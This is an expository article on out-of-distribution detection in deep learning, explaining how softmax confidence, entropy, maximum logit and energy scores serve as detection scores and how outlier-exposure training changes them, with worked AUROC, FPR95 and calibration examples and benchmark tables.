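# Uncertainty Estimates as Out-of-Distribution Scores, and Detection Scores as Uncertainty, in Deep Learning

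## What predictive uncertainty and out-of-distribution detection are, and how each is measured

In deep learning, predictive uncertainty measures how much doubt there is about a neural network's prediction for a particular input. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying inputs that come from a different distribution than the network's training data. Each is measured by one number per input, and engineers often use the same number for both. They treat high uncertainty as a sign that an input is OOD, or treat an OOD input as a reason to distrust the prediction.

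Suppose a classifier is trained only on photographs of cats and dogs. If a user gives it a badly blurred photograph of a cat, one of the two labels is right, and the question is which. If the user gives it a photograph of an airplane, neither label is right, and the question is whether the classifier should be given this input at all. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses almost this example to argue that detectors built on a classifier's uncertainty measure doubt about the label, when the task is to determine where the input came from.

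### Uncertainty about the label

The last layer of a classifier outputs one real number per class, the logit $z_k$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The largest of these probabilities is the confidence, also known as the maximum softmax probability (MSP). In an invented example, the blurred cat produces logits of 1.2 for "cat" and 1.0 for "dog", which give probabilities of 0.55 and 0.45, so the confidence is 0.55. The airplane produces logits of 4.0 and 1.0, so its confidence is 0.95. Li and colleagues point out that an airplane may get a confident label if it contains features that separate cats from dogs. The two probabilities have to sum to one, and no output stands for "neither". The exponential adds to the problem by turning modest differences between logits into large differences between probabilities, as Hendrycks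 and Gimpel (2016) noted in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*.

One can measure uncertainty as 1 minus the confidence, or as the entropy $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is largest when all classes are equally probable. With natural logarithms, the blurred cat has an entropy of 0.688, close to the two-class maximum of 0.693, and the airplane has an entropy of 0.19. The cat is the more uncertain input by both measures.

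Neither measure shows where the uncertainty comes from. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness or ambiguity that more data would not remove, while epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, which more data could remove. Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the two with a coin toss and a Swahili word. Before a fair toss, heads and tails each have probability one half, and knowing more about the coin would not improve the prediction. Someone who knows no Swahili and has to guess whether *kichwa* means "head" or "tail" would also give each answer a probability of one half, but could look the word up in a dictionary. A softmax output of 0.5 and 0.5 looks the same in both cases.

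The uncertainty about the blurred cat is mostly irreducible, like the uncertainty about the coin. If the blur has removed the ears and muzzle, more training photographs won't recover them. A sharper photograph would, so "irreducible" only makes sense for a fixed kind of input. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of two classes that overlap on one measured feature and separate once the learner has a second. The uncertainty about the airplane seems more like the epistemic uncertainty about the Swahili word. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026), a set of university lecture notes, accordingly treats accurate epistemic uncertainty as a requirement for OOD detection. But the airplane fits the epistemic category only loosely, because more photographs of cats and dogs would make the classifier better at telling cats from dogs without making either label right for the airplane.

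### What counts as out-of-distribution

Inputs from the same distribution as the training data are in-distribution (ID), and inputs from a different distribution are OOD. Taken literally, this definition makes much ordinary data OOD, because cameras, hospitals and weather differ. Researchers therefore classify shifts by what has changed. Semantic shift introduces new classes, such as the airplane. Covariate shift changes how inputs look but leaves their labels valid, as when images are blurred or drawings replace photographs.

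Standard benchmarks test only whether a detector finds semantic shift. *COOkeD* (2025), which proposes an ensemble detector, treats covariate-shifted images as ID because the classifier should be able to label them. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a public benchmark of about 40 detection methods, does the same, since a blurry dog should still be classified as a dog. Under that rule the blurred cat is ID, and a detector that flags it is wrong. Valdenegro-Toro, however, also counts cats and dogs of breeds missing from the training set as OOD. Zhang and colleagues also ran a harder "full-spectrum" test, in which corrupted and restyled images count as ID, and every current approach struggled. That suggests changes in appearance affect detection scores as well as new classes do.

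OOD inputs that closely resemble the training data are called near-OOD, and those that plainly do not are called far-OOD. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck, Zhang and colleagues take near-OOD images from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show specific objects. Their far-OOD images are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. They removed 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images that overlapped with CIFAR. The thousand classes of ImageNet-1K were too varied for them to sort OOD collections by content, so they grouped the collections by how poorly existing detectors did on each. Near-OOD detection on ImageNet is therefore harder by construction.

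A detector consists of a detection score $s(x)$ and a threshold $\lambda$. It flags the input as OOD when $s(x) \geq \lambda$ and accepts it otherwise. The score only has to be higher on OOD inputs than on ID ones, so it need not be a probability or even lie between 0 and 1. A common choice is the negative of the confidence.

### Grading a detector

Any threshold trades false alarms on ID inputs against missed OOD inputs. The usual summary, AUROC, avoids choosing one. The letters stand for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of OOD inputs the detector catches against the share of ID inputs it wrongly flags, over all thresholds. The area equals the probability that the score ranks a random OOD input as more suspicious than a random ID input, with ties counting half:

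$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_{\mathrm{OOD}} > s_{\mathrm{ID}}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(s_{\mathrm{OOD}} = s_{\mathrm{ID}})$$

A score that carries no information gets 50%, and a perfect one gets 100%.

For example, three ID inputs with confidences 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70 and two OOD inputs with confidences 0.80 and 0.60 form six ID–OOD pairs. The score orders a pair correctly when the ID input has the higher confidence.

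| | OOD input at 0.80 | OOD input at 0.60 |
|---|---|---|
| ID input at 0.95 | correct | correct |
| ID input at 0.90 | correct | correct |
| ID input at 0.70 | wrong | correct |

Five of the six pairs are in the right order, so AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. The area under the curve gives the same value. Flagging only the least confident input catches half of the OOD inputs with no false alarms. Raising the threshold past 0.70 adds a false alarm on one of the three ID inputs and catches no more OOD inputs. Raising it past 0.80 catches the second OOD input. The area is therefore 1/3 × 1/2 + 2/3 × 1 = 5/6.

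AUROC does not depend on how rare OOD inputs are, a weakness Hendrycks and Gimpel acknowledged. If one input in a thousand is OOD, and a detector catches 95% of OOD inputs but wrongly flags 5% of ID ones, fewer than two in a hundred flagged inputs will actually be OOD. The detector's AUROC would be the same if half the inputs were OOD.

FPR95 instead uses a single threshold, set so that 95% of one group is classified correctly, and measures the error rate on the other group. Lower is better. Papers differ on which group sets the threshold. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, set it to detect 95% of OOD inputs and measure the fraction of ID inputs wrongly flagged as OOD. Li and colleagues set it to accept 95% of ID inputs and measure the fraction of OOD inputs that are also accepted.

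With only five inputs, "95%" has to mean "all", but the two error rates still differ. Catching both OOD inputs requires flagging every score of 0.80 or below, which also flags one of the three ID inputs (33%). Accepting all three ID inputs requires accepting every score of 0.70 or above, which also lets through one of the two OOD inputs (50%).

Published FPR95 figures can cause the same confusion. Hendrycks and colleagues report an average of 63.5% for plain confidence on a classifier of scene photographs, and Li and colleagues report an average above 60% for confidence and similar scores on ImageNet models, but the first figure is a rate of false alarms and the second a rate of misses. The convention can also change between versions of a benchmark. The first version of *OpenOOD* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) treated ID inputs as the positive class, while version 1.5 treats OOD inputs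 as positive. This switch changes FPR95 but not AUROC, because reversing both the labels and the sign of the score preserves whether each pair of ID and OOD inputs is ranked correctly.

### Calibration, and why a good ranking can be a bad probability

A classifier is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that 80% of its predictions with confidence 0.8 are correct. A single prediction can't show whether a classifier is calibrated, so the usual procedure is to sort many predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with its accuracy.

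AUROC cannot replace this check. Squaring every confidence in the example above changes 0.95, 0.90, 0.80, 0.70 and 0.60 to 0.90, 0.81, 0.64, 0.49 and 0.36. The order is the same, so the same five pairs are ranked correctly and AUROC is still 0.83. If the original confidences were calibrated, 90 of every 100 predictions at 0.90 were right. After squaring, those predictions have a confidence of 0.81, but 90 of them are still right. The gap is larger for predictions at 0.70, whose new confidence of 0.49 is 21 percentage points below their accuracy. Any strictly increasing transformation leaves AUROC unchanged, a property that *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) calls isotonic invariance.

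Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and its average confidence was 91%, which makes no sense as a probability of being right. The same confidence still reached an AUROC of 90% as a detection score, because it was usually even higher on genuine digits.

A classifier can also be perfectly calibrated and still rank inputs no better than chance. Valdenegro-Toro describes one that outputs the same confidence for every input, equal to its overall accuracy. Every pair of inputs is tied, so its AUROC is 50%.

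Repairing calibration can still change AUROC in two ways. Some methods merge neighbouring values, and *Beyond ECE* (2026) notes that the resulting ties can shift AUROC slightly. In the example, mapping both 0.70 and 0.80 to 0.75 turns the one wrongly ordered pair into a tie and raises AUROC to 5.5/6, or 0.92. Temperature scaling, a popular repair, divides all logits by a constant before the softmax. This preserves the order of the confidences when there are two classes, but it can reorder inputs when there are more, because the confidence then depends on how all the runner-up classes compare with the winner. In Zhang and colleagues' results for ImageNet-1K, temperature scaling raised the near-OOD AUROC of plain confidence from 76.0% to 77.1%.

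A calibrated confidence equals the probability that the predicted label is right. For an OOD input from a new class, that probability is zero, but the largest of $K$ softmax probabilities is always at least $1/K$. The cat-and-dog classifier must give an airplane a confidence of at least 0.5, so no softmax confidence can be calibrated on a set of only airplanes.

### Abstaining, and the two directions of exchange

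Selective prediction uses uncertainty to decide which inputs a model should abstain on, so that it errs less on the rest. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, describe it in terms of coverage, the share of inputs the model accepts, and risk, the average loss on those inputs. If a classifier gets 10 of 100 inputs wrong, and abstaining on the 20 it is least confident about removes 8 of the errors, coverage drops to 80% and the error rate falls from 10% to 2.5%.

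When coverage is fixed, only the ranking of the scores matters. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025), drawing on work by Rabanser and Papernot, finds that order-preserving calibration therefore cannot bring a selective classifier closer to the ideal ordering. The scores' values matter when the threshold has a specific meaning. For example, a hospital that accepts only predictions with at least a 90% chance of being right needs accurate confidences, and squaring accurate confidences would make it reject cases it meant to keep.

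Selective prediction and OOD detection can use the same score and the same metric, AUROC, but selective prediction separates right predictions from wrong ones, while OOD detection separates ID inputs from OOD inputs. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated these as two problems from the start. Confidence on CIFAR-10 reached an AUROC of 93% for finding errors and 95% for finding photographs of scenes. Abstaining on the blurred cat is sensible selective prediction, but flagging it as OOD is a false alarm by the benchmarks' rule.

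Researchers use uncertainty estimates as scores for detecting OOD inputs. Valdenegro-Toro calls model uncertainty the "premier method" for OOD detection, and both Lee and colleagues in 2018 and Hendrycks and colleagues trained classifiers to make their confidence better at detecting OOD inputs. Researchers also use measures of how unlike the training data an input looks as uncertainty estimates. Paplhám and colleagues' comparison of uncertainty methods includes DDU and SNGP, which rely on density or distance in a network's internal features, and Meinke and Hein in 2020 built a density model into the confidence. In general, neither kind of score can exactly replace the other, because the best possible detection score depends only on how likely an input is under each distribution, while the chance of a wrong prediction also depends on the labels.

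## Reading a detection score off a classifier's confidence

The simplest way to turn uncertainty into a detection score is to leave the classifier unchanged and flag every input on which its confidence falls below a threshold. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested this in 2016 on images, text and speech, and used the same confidence score to detect the classifier's mistakes. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining the term "out-of-distribution detection" and with showing that a model of the labels can detect such inputs without a model of the inputs. Thresholding confidence is still the most-cited approach of its kind, according to *SABRE* (2026), which presents a method for choosing among detectors.

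### The 2016 baseline

Hendrycks and Gimpel trained ordinary classifiers without any OOD data and recorded their confidence on test data. To study errors, they measured how well confidence separated the test inputs the classifier got right from those it got wrong. To study OOD detection, they mixed the test inputs with inputs from another source.

| Classifier's task | AUROC for errors | OOD inputs | AUROC for OOD inputs |
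|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 97% | Typeface letters | 85% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | 87% | Photographs of scenes | 91% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 82% | Product reviews | 95% |
| Topic, 15 newsgroups | 89% | Five held-out newsgroups | 75% |
| Parts of speech in newspaper text | 96% | Weblogs | 61% |

Confidence beat chance on every task, but a high AUROC for detecting errors did not always come with a high AUROC for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. The part-of-speech tagger's confidence was excellent at finding its errors and poor at telling weblogs from newspapers. That low figure is not obviously a failure, because a noun in a weblog is still a noun. The 95% on product reviews is hard to interpret for the same reason, since they are positive or negative just as film reviews are. Both are covariate shifts, which a detector should accept under the rule that most benchmarks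 now follow.

Confidence averaged 86% on digits that the classifier got wrong and 93% on words from weblogs. A threshold of 50% would flag very few of these inputs, so an engineer has to choose the threshold from the confidences of ID inputs.

One of Hendrycks and Gimpel's speech experiments shows the difference between the two jobs more clearly. They added background noise to recordings, which raised a classifier's error rate on short frames of speech only from 29.7% to 30.4%. Across these recordings and a set of Chinese speech, confidence detected the OOD inputs with an average AUROC of 80%. An added network component, trained to tell clean recordings from artificially noised ones, reached 97%, although the test used different types of noise from those in its training. On restaurant noise, confidence reached 68% and the added component 95%. Hendrycks and Gimpel's explanation is that the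 noise barely impaired the classifier, so its confidence should not be expected to change much.

### Four scores from the same logits

Confidence and entropy are only two of the scores that an engineer can compute from a classifier's output. Two others use the logits $z_k$ directly:

$$\text{maximum logit} = \max_k z_k \qquad \text{energy} = -\log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

Low confidence, high entropy, a low maximum logit and high energy all count as signs that an input is OOD. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart et al., 2019) proposed the maximum logit, and *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens et al., 2020) proposed the energy score. The general formula for the energy score also has a temperature, which is 1 here.

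If a three-class classifier gives an input logits of 5, 2 and 1, their exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 158.5. The confidence is 148.4/158.5, or 0.936, and the energy is −log 158.5, or −5.07. The table adds two other invented inputs.

| Logits | Confidence | Entropy | Maximum logit | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2, 1 | 0.936 | 0.274 | 5 | −5.07 |
| 1, −2, −3 | 0.936 | 0.274 | 1 | −1.07 |
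| 5, 5, 1 | 0.495 | 0.739 | 5 | −5.70 |

Each of the second input's logits is 4 lower than the first input's. Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so confidence and entropy are the same for both inputs. The maximum logit and the energy differ between them, and both rank the second input as the most likely of the three to be out-of-distribution. Confidence and entropy instead rank the third input as the most likely, because two of its classes are tied.

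Confidence and entropy usually agree closely, and with two classes they rank inputs identically. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried scoring inputs by how far the probabilities are from uniform, which amounts to entropy with the sign reversed, and got results close to those from confidence.

The energy score is related to confidence by an identity that Liu and colleagues derive:

$$\log(\text{confidence}) = \text{energy} + \text{maximum logit}$$

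For the first input, −5.07 + 5 = −0.07, which is the logarithm of 0.936. ID inputs tend to have lower energy and a higher maximum logit, so the two terms partly cancel and confidence loses information that each carries. Liu and colleagues report a CIFAR-10 classifier with a confidence of 1.0 on a CIFAR-10 test image and 0.99 on a photograph of a house number, while the energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

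They also give a theoretical reason to prefer energy. One can read $e^{-E(x)}$, where $E(x)$ is the energy, as an unnormalised probability density over inputs, and they argue that training lowers the energy of the training data. But the usual classification loss does not guarantee this, because it depends only on the softmax probabilities. Adding a constant to all the logits of an input changes its energy but not its loss. The first two inputs in the table, for example, have the same loss whichever label is right. If familiar inputs have low energy, it is because of how networks happen to learn.

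The energy score improved detection, but unevenly. Liu and colleagues compared it with confidence on a CIFAR-10 classifier, using six OOD collections. At thresholds that accepted 95% of ID images, the confidence score wrongly accepted an average of 51.0% of OOD images, and the energy score 33.0%. Average AUROC rose only from 90.9% to 91.9% with energy, and it fell on textures and house numbers.

The case for the maximum logit rests on the third row of the table. Many of ImageNet's thousand classes look alike, so a classifier may split its probability among several of them, lowering its confidence even when the object is familiar. Logits don't have to sum to a fixed total, so two can be high at once. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues found that replacing confidence with the maximum logit raised average AUROC from 85.2% to 87.2% on ImageNet and from 76.0% to 85.8% on Places365, a collection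 of scenes in 365 classes. On CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are more distinct, the gain was 0.14 points. Much of the Places365 gain came from computer-generated blobs, where AUROC rose from 72% to 98%. On photographs of scenes from other classes, a harder test, it rose from 61% to 64%.

### Why confidence often falls on unfamiliar inputs

The last layer of a classifier computes each logit as a weighted sum of features, which are the numbers that the earlier layers extract from the input. Training rewards features that respond strongly to evidence for one class over the others. An input with little of that evidence tends to produce weak features, so the logits lie close together and confidence is low. This need not happen, but it would explain why better classifiers tend to be better detectors. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) cites earlier work that found a correlation between a network's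 ID accuracy and how well its confidence detects OOD inputs. Li and colleagues studied 54 ImageNet models and found a nearly linear relationship among the less accurate ones. Above about 75% accuracy, the relationship weakened and the pretraining data mattered more.

Confidence, maximum logit and energy are all computed from the logits, so they miss differences that lie only in the part of the features the last layer ignores. The airplane that a cat-and-dog classifier labels confidently is an example. *CORE* (2026) calls this a shared blind spot and proposes a detector that also uses the ignored part.

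### Why confidence can approach 100% far from the data

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that in ReLU networks, a very common type, confidence rises for inputs that are nothing like the training data. In a ReLU network, each hidden unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network is an affine function, with logits $z(x) = Vx + a$ for some matrix $V$ and vector $a$. The on-off patterns divide the input space into finitely many convex regions, each with its own $V$ and $a$.

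Now take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The scaled input $\alpha x$ moves outward along a ray. Because the regions are convex, a ray that leaves a region can never re-enter it, and because there are finitely many regions, the ray must eventually stay in one for good. From there on, the difference between the logits of two classes $k$ and $l$ is

$$z_k(\alpha x) - z_l(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k - v_l)\cdot x + (a_k - a_l)$$

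where $v_k$ is the row of $V$ for class $k$. Let $k$ be the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$. Its lead over every other class grows in proportion to $\alpha$, and its probability is

$$p_k(\alpha x) = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{l \neq k} e^{-(z_k(\alpha x) - z_l(\alpha x))}}$$

Every exponential in the sum shrinks to zero, so the probability approaches 1. With two classes and a lead of $0.2\alpha - 1$, for example, the confidence is 0.73 at $\alpha = 10$ and 0.9999 at $\alpha = 50$.

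The proof requires that no region's $V$ has two identical rows, and Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine a normally trained network violating this condition. The result then holds for almost every direction, and the exceptions are those in which two classes tie exactly. Temperature scaling doesn't help, because dividing the logits by a constant only slows their growth. Hein and colleagues also show that in a radial basis function network, whose outputs fade with distance from stored training points, confidence falls towards $1/K$ for $K$ classes, so the softmax is not the cause of the high confidence.

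Entropy goes to zero along the same ray, so it fails too. Whether the maximum logit and energy also fail depends on the sign of $v_k \cdot x$ for the winning class. If it is positive, the maximum logit grows without limit and the energy falls without limit, so both scores make the input look increasingly familiar. If it is negative, all the logits fall, and both scores correctly mark the input as unfamiliar even though confidence still approaches 1.

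The theorem is about inputs of unlimited size, but pixel values have a fixed range. Hein and colleagues checked how much this matters by multiplying random noise images until each classifier was 99.9% confident. The median factor needed was 1.5 for a classifier of handwritten digits and 8.1 for a CIFAR-10 classifier. They then brought the pixels back into the valid range, and more than 98% of the images still received a confidence above 95% from each of the four classifiers they tested. When they instead made small changes to noise images to raise the confidence, the CIFAR-10 classifier's average confidence rounded to 100%. Its AUROC was 3.5%, far worse than chance, because the noise nearly always received higher confidence than real photographs. Training a network to give low confidence on outside data makes such failures rarer, and building a density model into the confidence can provably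 prevent them far from the training data.

### When doubt about the label misleads the detector

Most OOD inputs a classifier receives are ordinary photographs or sentences, to which the theorem barely applies. Li and colleagues tested whether logit-based scores also fail in this setting. They expected failures on ambiguous ID inputs, like the blurred cat, and on confidently labelled OOD inputs, like the airplane.

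For the first, Li and colleagues used ImageNet photographs that human annotators had given more than one valid label. A picture of a desk, for example, may also show a keyboard and a mouse, all of which are ImageNet classes. Five networks, including one pretrained on internet-scale data, were on average clearly more uncertain about these photographs than about other ID images. When Li and colleagues tried to separate the photographs from ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images from classes outside the usual thousand, the AUROC was only about 60%. This result shows which ID images a detector will wrongly flag, but it does not describe ImageNet as a whole, because they chose the photographs for their ambiguity.

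The second kind of failure is easy to produce on a small scale. Li and colleagues trained a network to tell automobiles from trucks, then showed it pictures of dogs. It confidently labelled many of the dogs as trucks, and its confidence on dogs was nearly indistinguishable from its confidence on trucks. Large models had similar trouble with striped textures. Every score the researchers tried did about as well as chance at separating these from ImageNet photographs. Valdenegro-Toro found both kinds of failure in one experiment, in which a digit classifier was very uncertain about some digits and very certain about some pictures of clothing.

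To see how common the second failure is, Li and colleagues ran 14 ImageNet models on three OOD collections. At thresholds that accepted 95% of ID images, confidence accepted 66.5% of OOD images on average. The averages for maximum logit, energy and entropy were also above 60%, so switching to another logit score did not solve the problem.

They repeated the test on text with BART, a language model they used to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its ID accuracy was 96.3%. It accepted 95–96% of the examples in SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs based on image captions, and 83–88% of those in QNLI, which comes from questions about Wikipedia articles. (The paper's text gives a figure above 92% for QNLI, which does not match its table.) The SNLI result is weaker evidence of failure because SNLI uses the same three labels as BART's training data.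 That makes it a covariate shift, and under most benchmarks a detector should accept its examples. The high acceptance rate on QNLI is a failure, because QNLI is a different task with different labels, asking whether a sentence answers a question.

### How plain confidence compares today

The usual reply is that other detectors have not done much better. Li and colleagues themselves say that simple scores such as confidence tend to match the state of the art, even on more sophisticated benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues' AUROCs for OpenOOD v1.5 support this for near-OOD inputs. The last row of the table gives the best result among "post-hoc" detectors, which work on an already trained classifier.

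| | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet-200, near | ImageNet-200, far | ImageNet-1K, near | ImageNet-1K, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 88.0% | 90.7% | 83.3% | 90.1% | 76.0% | 85.2% |
| Maximum logit | 87.5% | 91.1% | 82.9% | 91.1% | 76.5% | 89.6% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% | 82.5% | 90.9% | 75.9% | 89.5% |
| Best post-hoc detector | 90.6% | 93.5% | 83.7% | 93.9% | 78.2% | 95.7% |

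On ImageNet-200, a 200-class subset of ImageNet, temperature-scaled confidence was the only post-hoc method that beat plain confidence on near-OOD images. On ImageNet-1K, plain confidence trailed the best detector by about two points on near-OOD images and by more than ten on far-OOD images. Maximum logit and energy closed roughly four points of the far-OOD gap.

The best detector also depends on the dataset. ASH, which prunes a network's internal activations before computing a score, came first on ImageNet-1K but was more than ten points behind the classifier's confidence on CIFAR-10. *CORE* found that scores based on logits were the most consistent group across network architectures.

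A newer benchmark, *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), takes its OOD images from ImageNet's own validation set. Confidence reached AUROCs of 72–76% across eight models. Detectors that measure distance in a network's features were the best or within 2.3 points of the best on every model, while those that reshape activations or weights, such as ASH, were the weakest group. None of the 21 detectors got FPR95 below 64.4% on any model. The model that did best on other OOD collections averaged an FPR95 of 21.2% on them, using the best detector for each, but had an FPR95 of 65.0% on Fi-ImageNet-1k.

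## Training classifiers to be unsure about outside data

A classifier is ordinarily trained only on inputs that belong to one of its classes, so nothing discourages it from assigning 95% confidence to an input that belongs to none of them. The direct remedy is to train it on inputs from outside the task as well, and to penalise confident predictions on them. The detector is still a threshold on confidence, but the classifier has now been trained to give outside inputs low confidence.

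Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017) built a training method on this idea in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*. They generate the outside data, known as auxiliary outliers, with a second network. A year later, Hendrycks and colleagues used the same loss in a method they call Outlier Exposure, but they take the outliers from large public collections.

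### The confidence loss

The loss they share has two terms:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\text{ID}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim\text{outliers}}\big[\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p(x'))\big]$$

The first term is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, which is small when the classifier gives the correct label $y$ a high probability. The second term measures how far the prediction for an outlier $x'$ is from $U$, the uniform distribution, which gives each of the $K$ classes a probability of $1/K$. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much this second term counts. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which here works out to

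$$\mathrm{KL}(U\,\|\,p) = -\log K - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \log p_k$$

It is zero for a flat prediction and grows without limit as the probability of any class approaches zero. For the cat-and-dog classifier it takes these values:

| Prediction for an outlier | Second term |
|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.55, 0.45 | 0.005 |
| 0.95, 0.05 | 0.83 |
| 0.999, 0.001 | 2.76 |

Hendrycks and colleagues instead use the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution. This loss is larger by the constant $\log K$, so minimizing it trains the classifier in the same way.

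The slope of the second term with respect to the logit $z_k$ is $p_k - 1/K$. For the airplane, with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, training lowers the larger logit and raises the smaller one, each with a slope of magnitude 0.45, until the two are equal. A training image labelled half "cat" and half "dog" would have the same effect. The loss therefore trains the classifier to represent doubt about where an input came from as doubt about its label. If training succeeds, an airplane gets the same output as a cat too blurred to tell from a dog.

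### Generating outliers near the boundary

Images that show neither a cat nor a dog are too varied to sample in full. Lee and colleagues argue that outliers close to the training data are more useful than distant ones, and they illustrate this with an example in two dimensions. Two classes of points, each drawn from a Gaussian distribution, lie inside a square box from −50 to 50 in both directions. A small network trained with 100 outliers scattered over the whole box was still confident in areas near the two classes where it had no labelled data. When the 100 outliers came from a smaller box, from −20 to 20, the network was confident only where the labelled points lay and unsure in the rest of the large box.

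The smaller box has 16% of the area, so its outliers were about six times as dense. About 625 points would cover the large box at the same density, which is easy in two dimensions. But a 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph has 3,072 dimensions, and no practical number of outliers would fill that space. The hope is that low confidence at the boundary spreads outwards. In a ReLU network, the theorem of Hein and colleagues limits how far it can spread.

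To get such outliers for images, Lee and colleagues use a generative adversarial network (GAN). It consists of a generator $G$, which turns random numbers into images, and a discriminator $D$, which estimates the probability that an image is real. An ordinary GAN trains the generator to produce images that the discriminator takes for real ones. Lee and colleagues train the classifier, with parameters $\theta$, alongside it. The joint objective has three parts:

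$$\min_G\,\max_D\,\min_\theta\; \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[-\log p_y(x)]}_{\text{classification}} + \underbrace{\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{G}[\mathrm{KL}(U\|p(x))]}_{\text{flat predictions}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ID}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{G}[\log(1-D(x))]}_{\text{realism}}$$

The classifier and the generator share the middle part. It pushes the generated images away from anything the classifier labels confidently, while the realism part pulls them towards the training data. The two pressures should balance at the edge of the training distribution. Training repeats three updates, each of which leaves the other two networks fixed:

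1. The discriminator gets better at telling a batch of real images from a batch of generated ones.
2. The generator changes so that its images get a higher score for realism and a flatter prediction from the classifier.
3. The classifier lowers the confidence loss on a batch of labelled images and a batch of generated ones.

In a two-dimensional test, an ordinary GAN's points covered the dense middle of the data, while the new GAN's points lay around the data's edge. The separation was less clear on handwritten digits, where some of the generated outliers still looked like digits.

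Lee and colleagues use confidence as a stand-in for density. They treat an image with a flat prediction as improbable under the training distribution, but a blurred photo of a cat can get a flat prediction without being improbable. They also say that the alternating updates must converge because they steadily lower the objective, but the discriminator's update raises it.

The choice of outliers greatly affected how well a CIFAR-10 classifier detected OOD images. The table gives the share detected at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

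| OOD images | Ordinary training | House numbers as outliers | Generated outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 13.7% | 99.8% | 25.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 13.6% | 9.9% | 35.0% |
| Scenes (LSUN) | 14.0% | 10.5% | 39.1% |

Training with house numbers as outliers taught the classifier to detect house numbers but made it slightly worse at detecting everything else. Lee and colleagues then swapped the two collections. A house-number classifier trained with CIFAR-10 photographs as outliers detected all of the LSUN scenes, up from 46.3%. With generated outliers instead, it detected 98.9%. The obvious difference between the two collections is that CIFAR-10 is much more varied.

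The gains for CIFAR-10 were over a weak baseline. The ordinary classifier was only 80% accurate, and its confidence had an AUROC of 40.7% on LSUN, worse than chance. Generated outliers raised this to 75.1%, well below what Hendrycks and Gimpel had got from plain confidence on a different collection of scenes. Lee and colleagues also tuned $\lambda$, the batch size and the learning rate separately for each OOD collection, using 1,000 of its images, and reported the best test result. Their figures therefore measure the method's performance when an engineer already has examples of the inputs to detect.

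They compared the flat target with the more obvious choice of an extra class for outliers. A classifier trained with house numbers as the extra class detected 99.6% of house numbers but none of the Tiny ImageNet or LSUN images. Li and colleagues found a milder version of the same problem when they trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the extra class. It detected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the ID classes.

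### Outlier Exposure

Hendrycks and colleagues used real data as outliers instead of a generator. For classifiers of small images, the outliers came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of web images. For Tiny ImageNet and the scene collection Places365, they came from a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes. For text classifiers, the outliers were sentences from Wikipedia. The researchers removed images that also appeared in CIFAR or in the usual thousand ImageNet classes, to keep the outliers separate from the test data.

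They fine-tuned trained classifiers with the confidence loss, using ten passes through the data in most of the image experiments. They set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for images and 1.0 for text after testing on noise and on distorted ID images, such as photographs cut into 16 squares and shuffled. Unlike Lee and colleagues, they did not tune on the test collections. FPR95 here measures false alarms on ID images.

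| ID images | FPR95, ordinary | FPR95, with outliers | AUROC, ordinary | AUROC, with outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 6.3% | 0.1% | 98.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 9.5% | 89.3% | 97.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 62.7% | 38.5% | 73.1% | 87.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 66.3% | 14.0% | 64.9% | 92.2% |
| Places365 | 63.5% | 28.2% | 66.5% | 90.6% |

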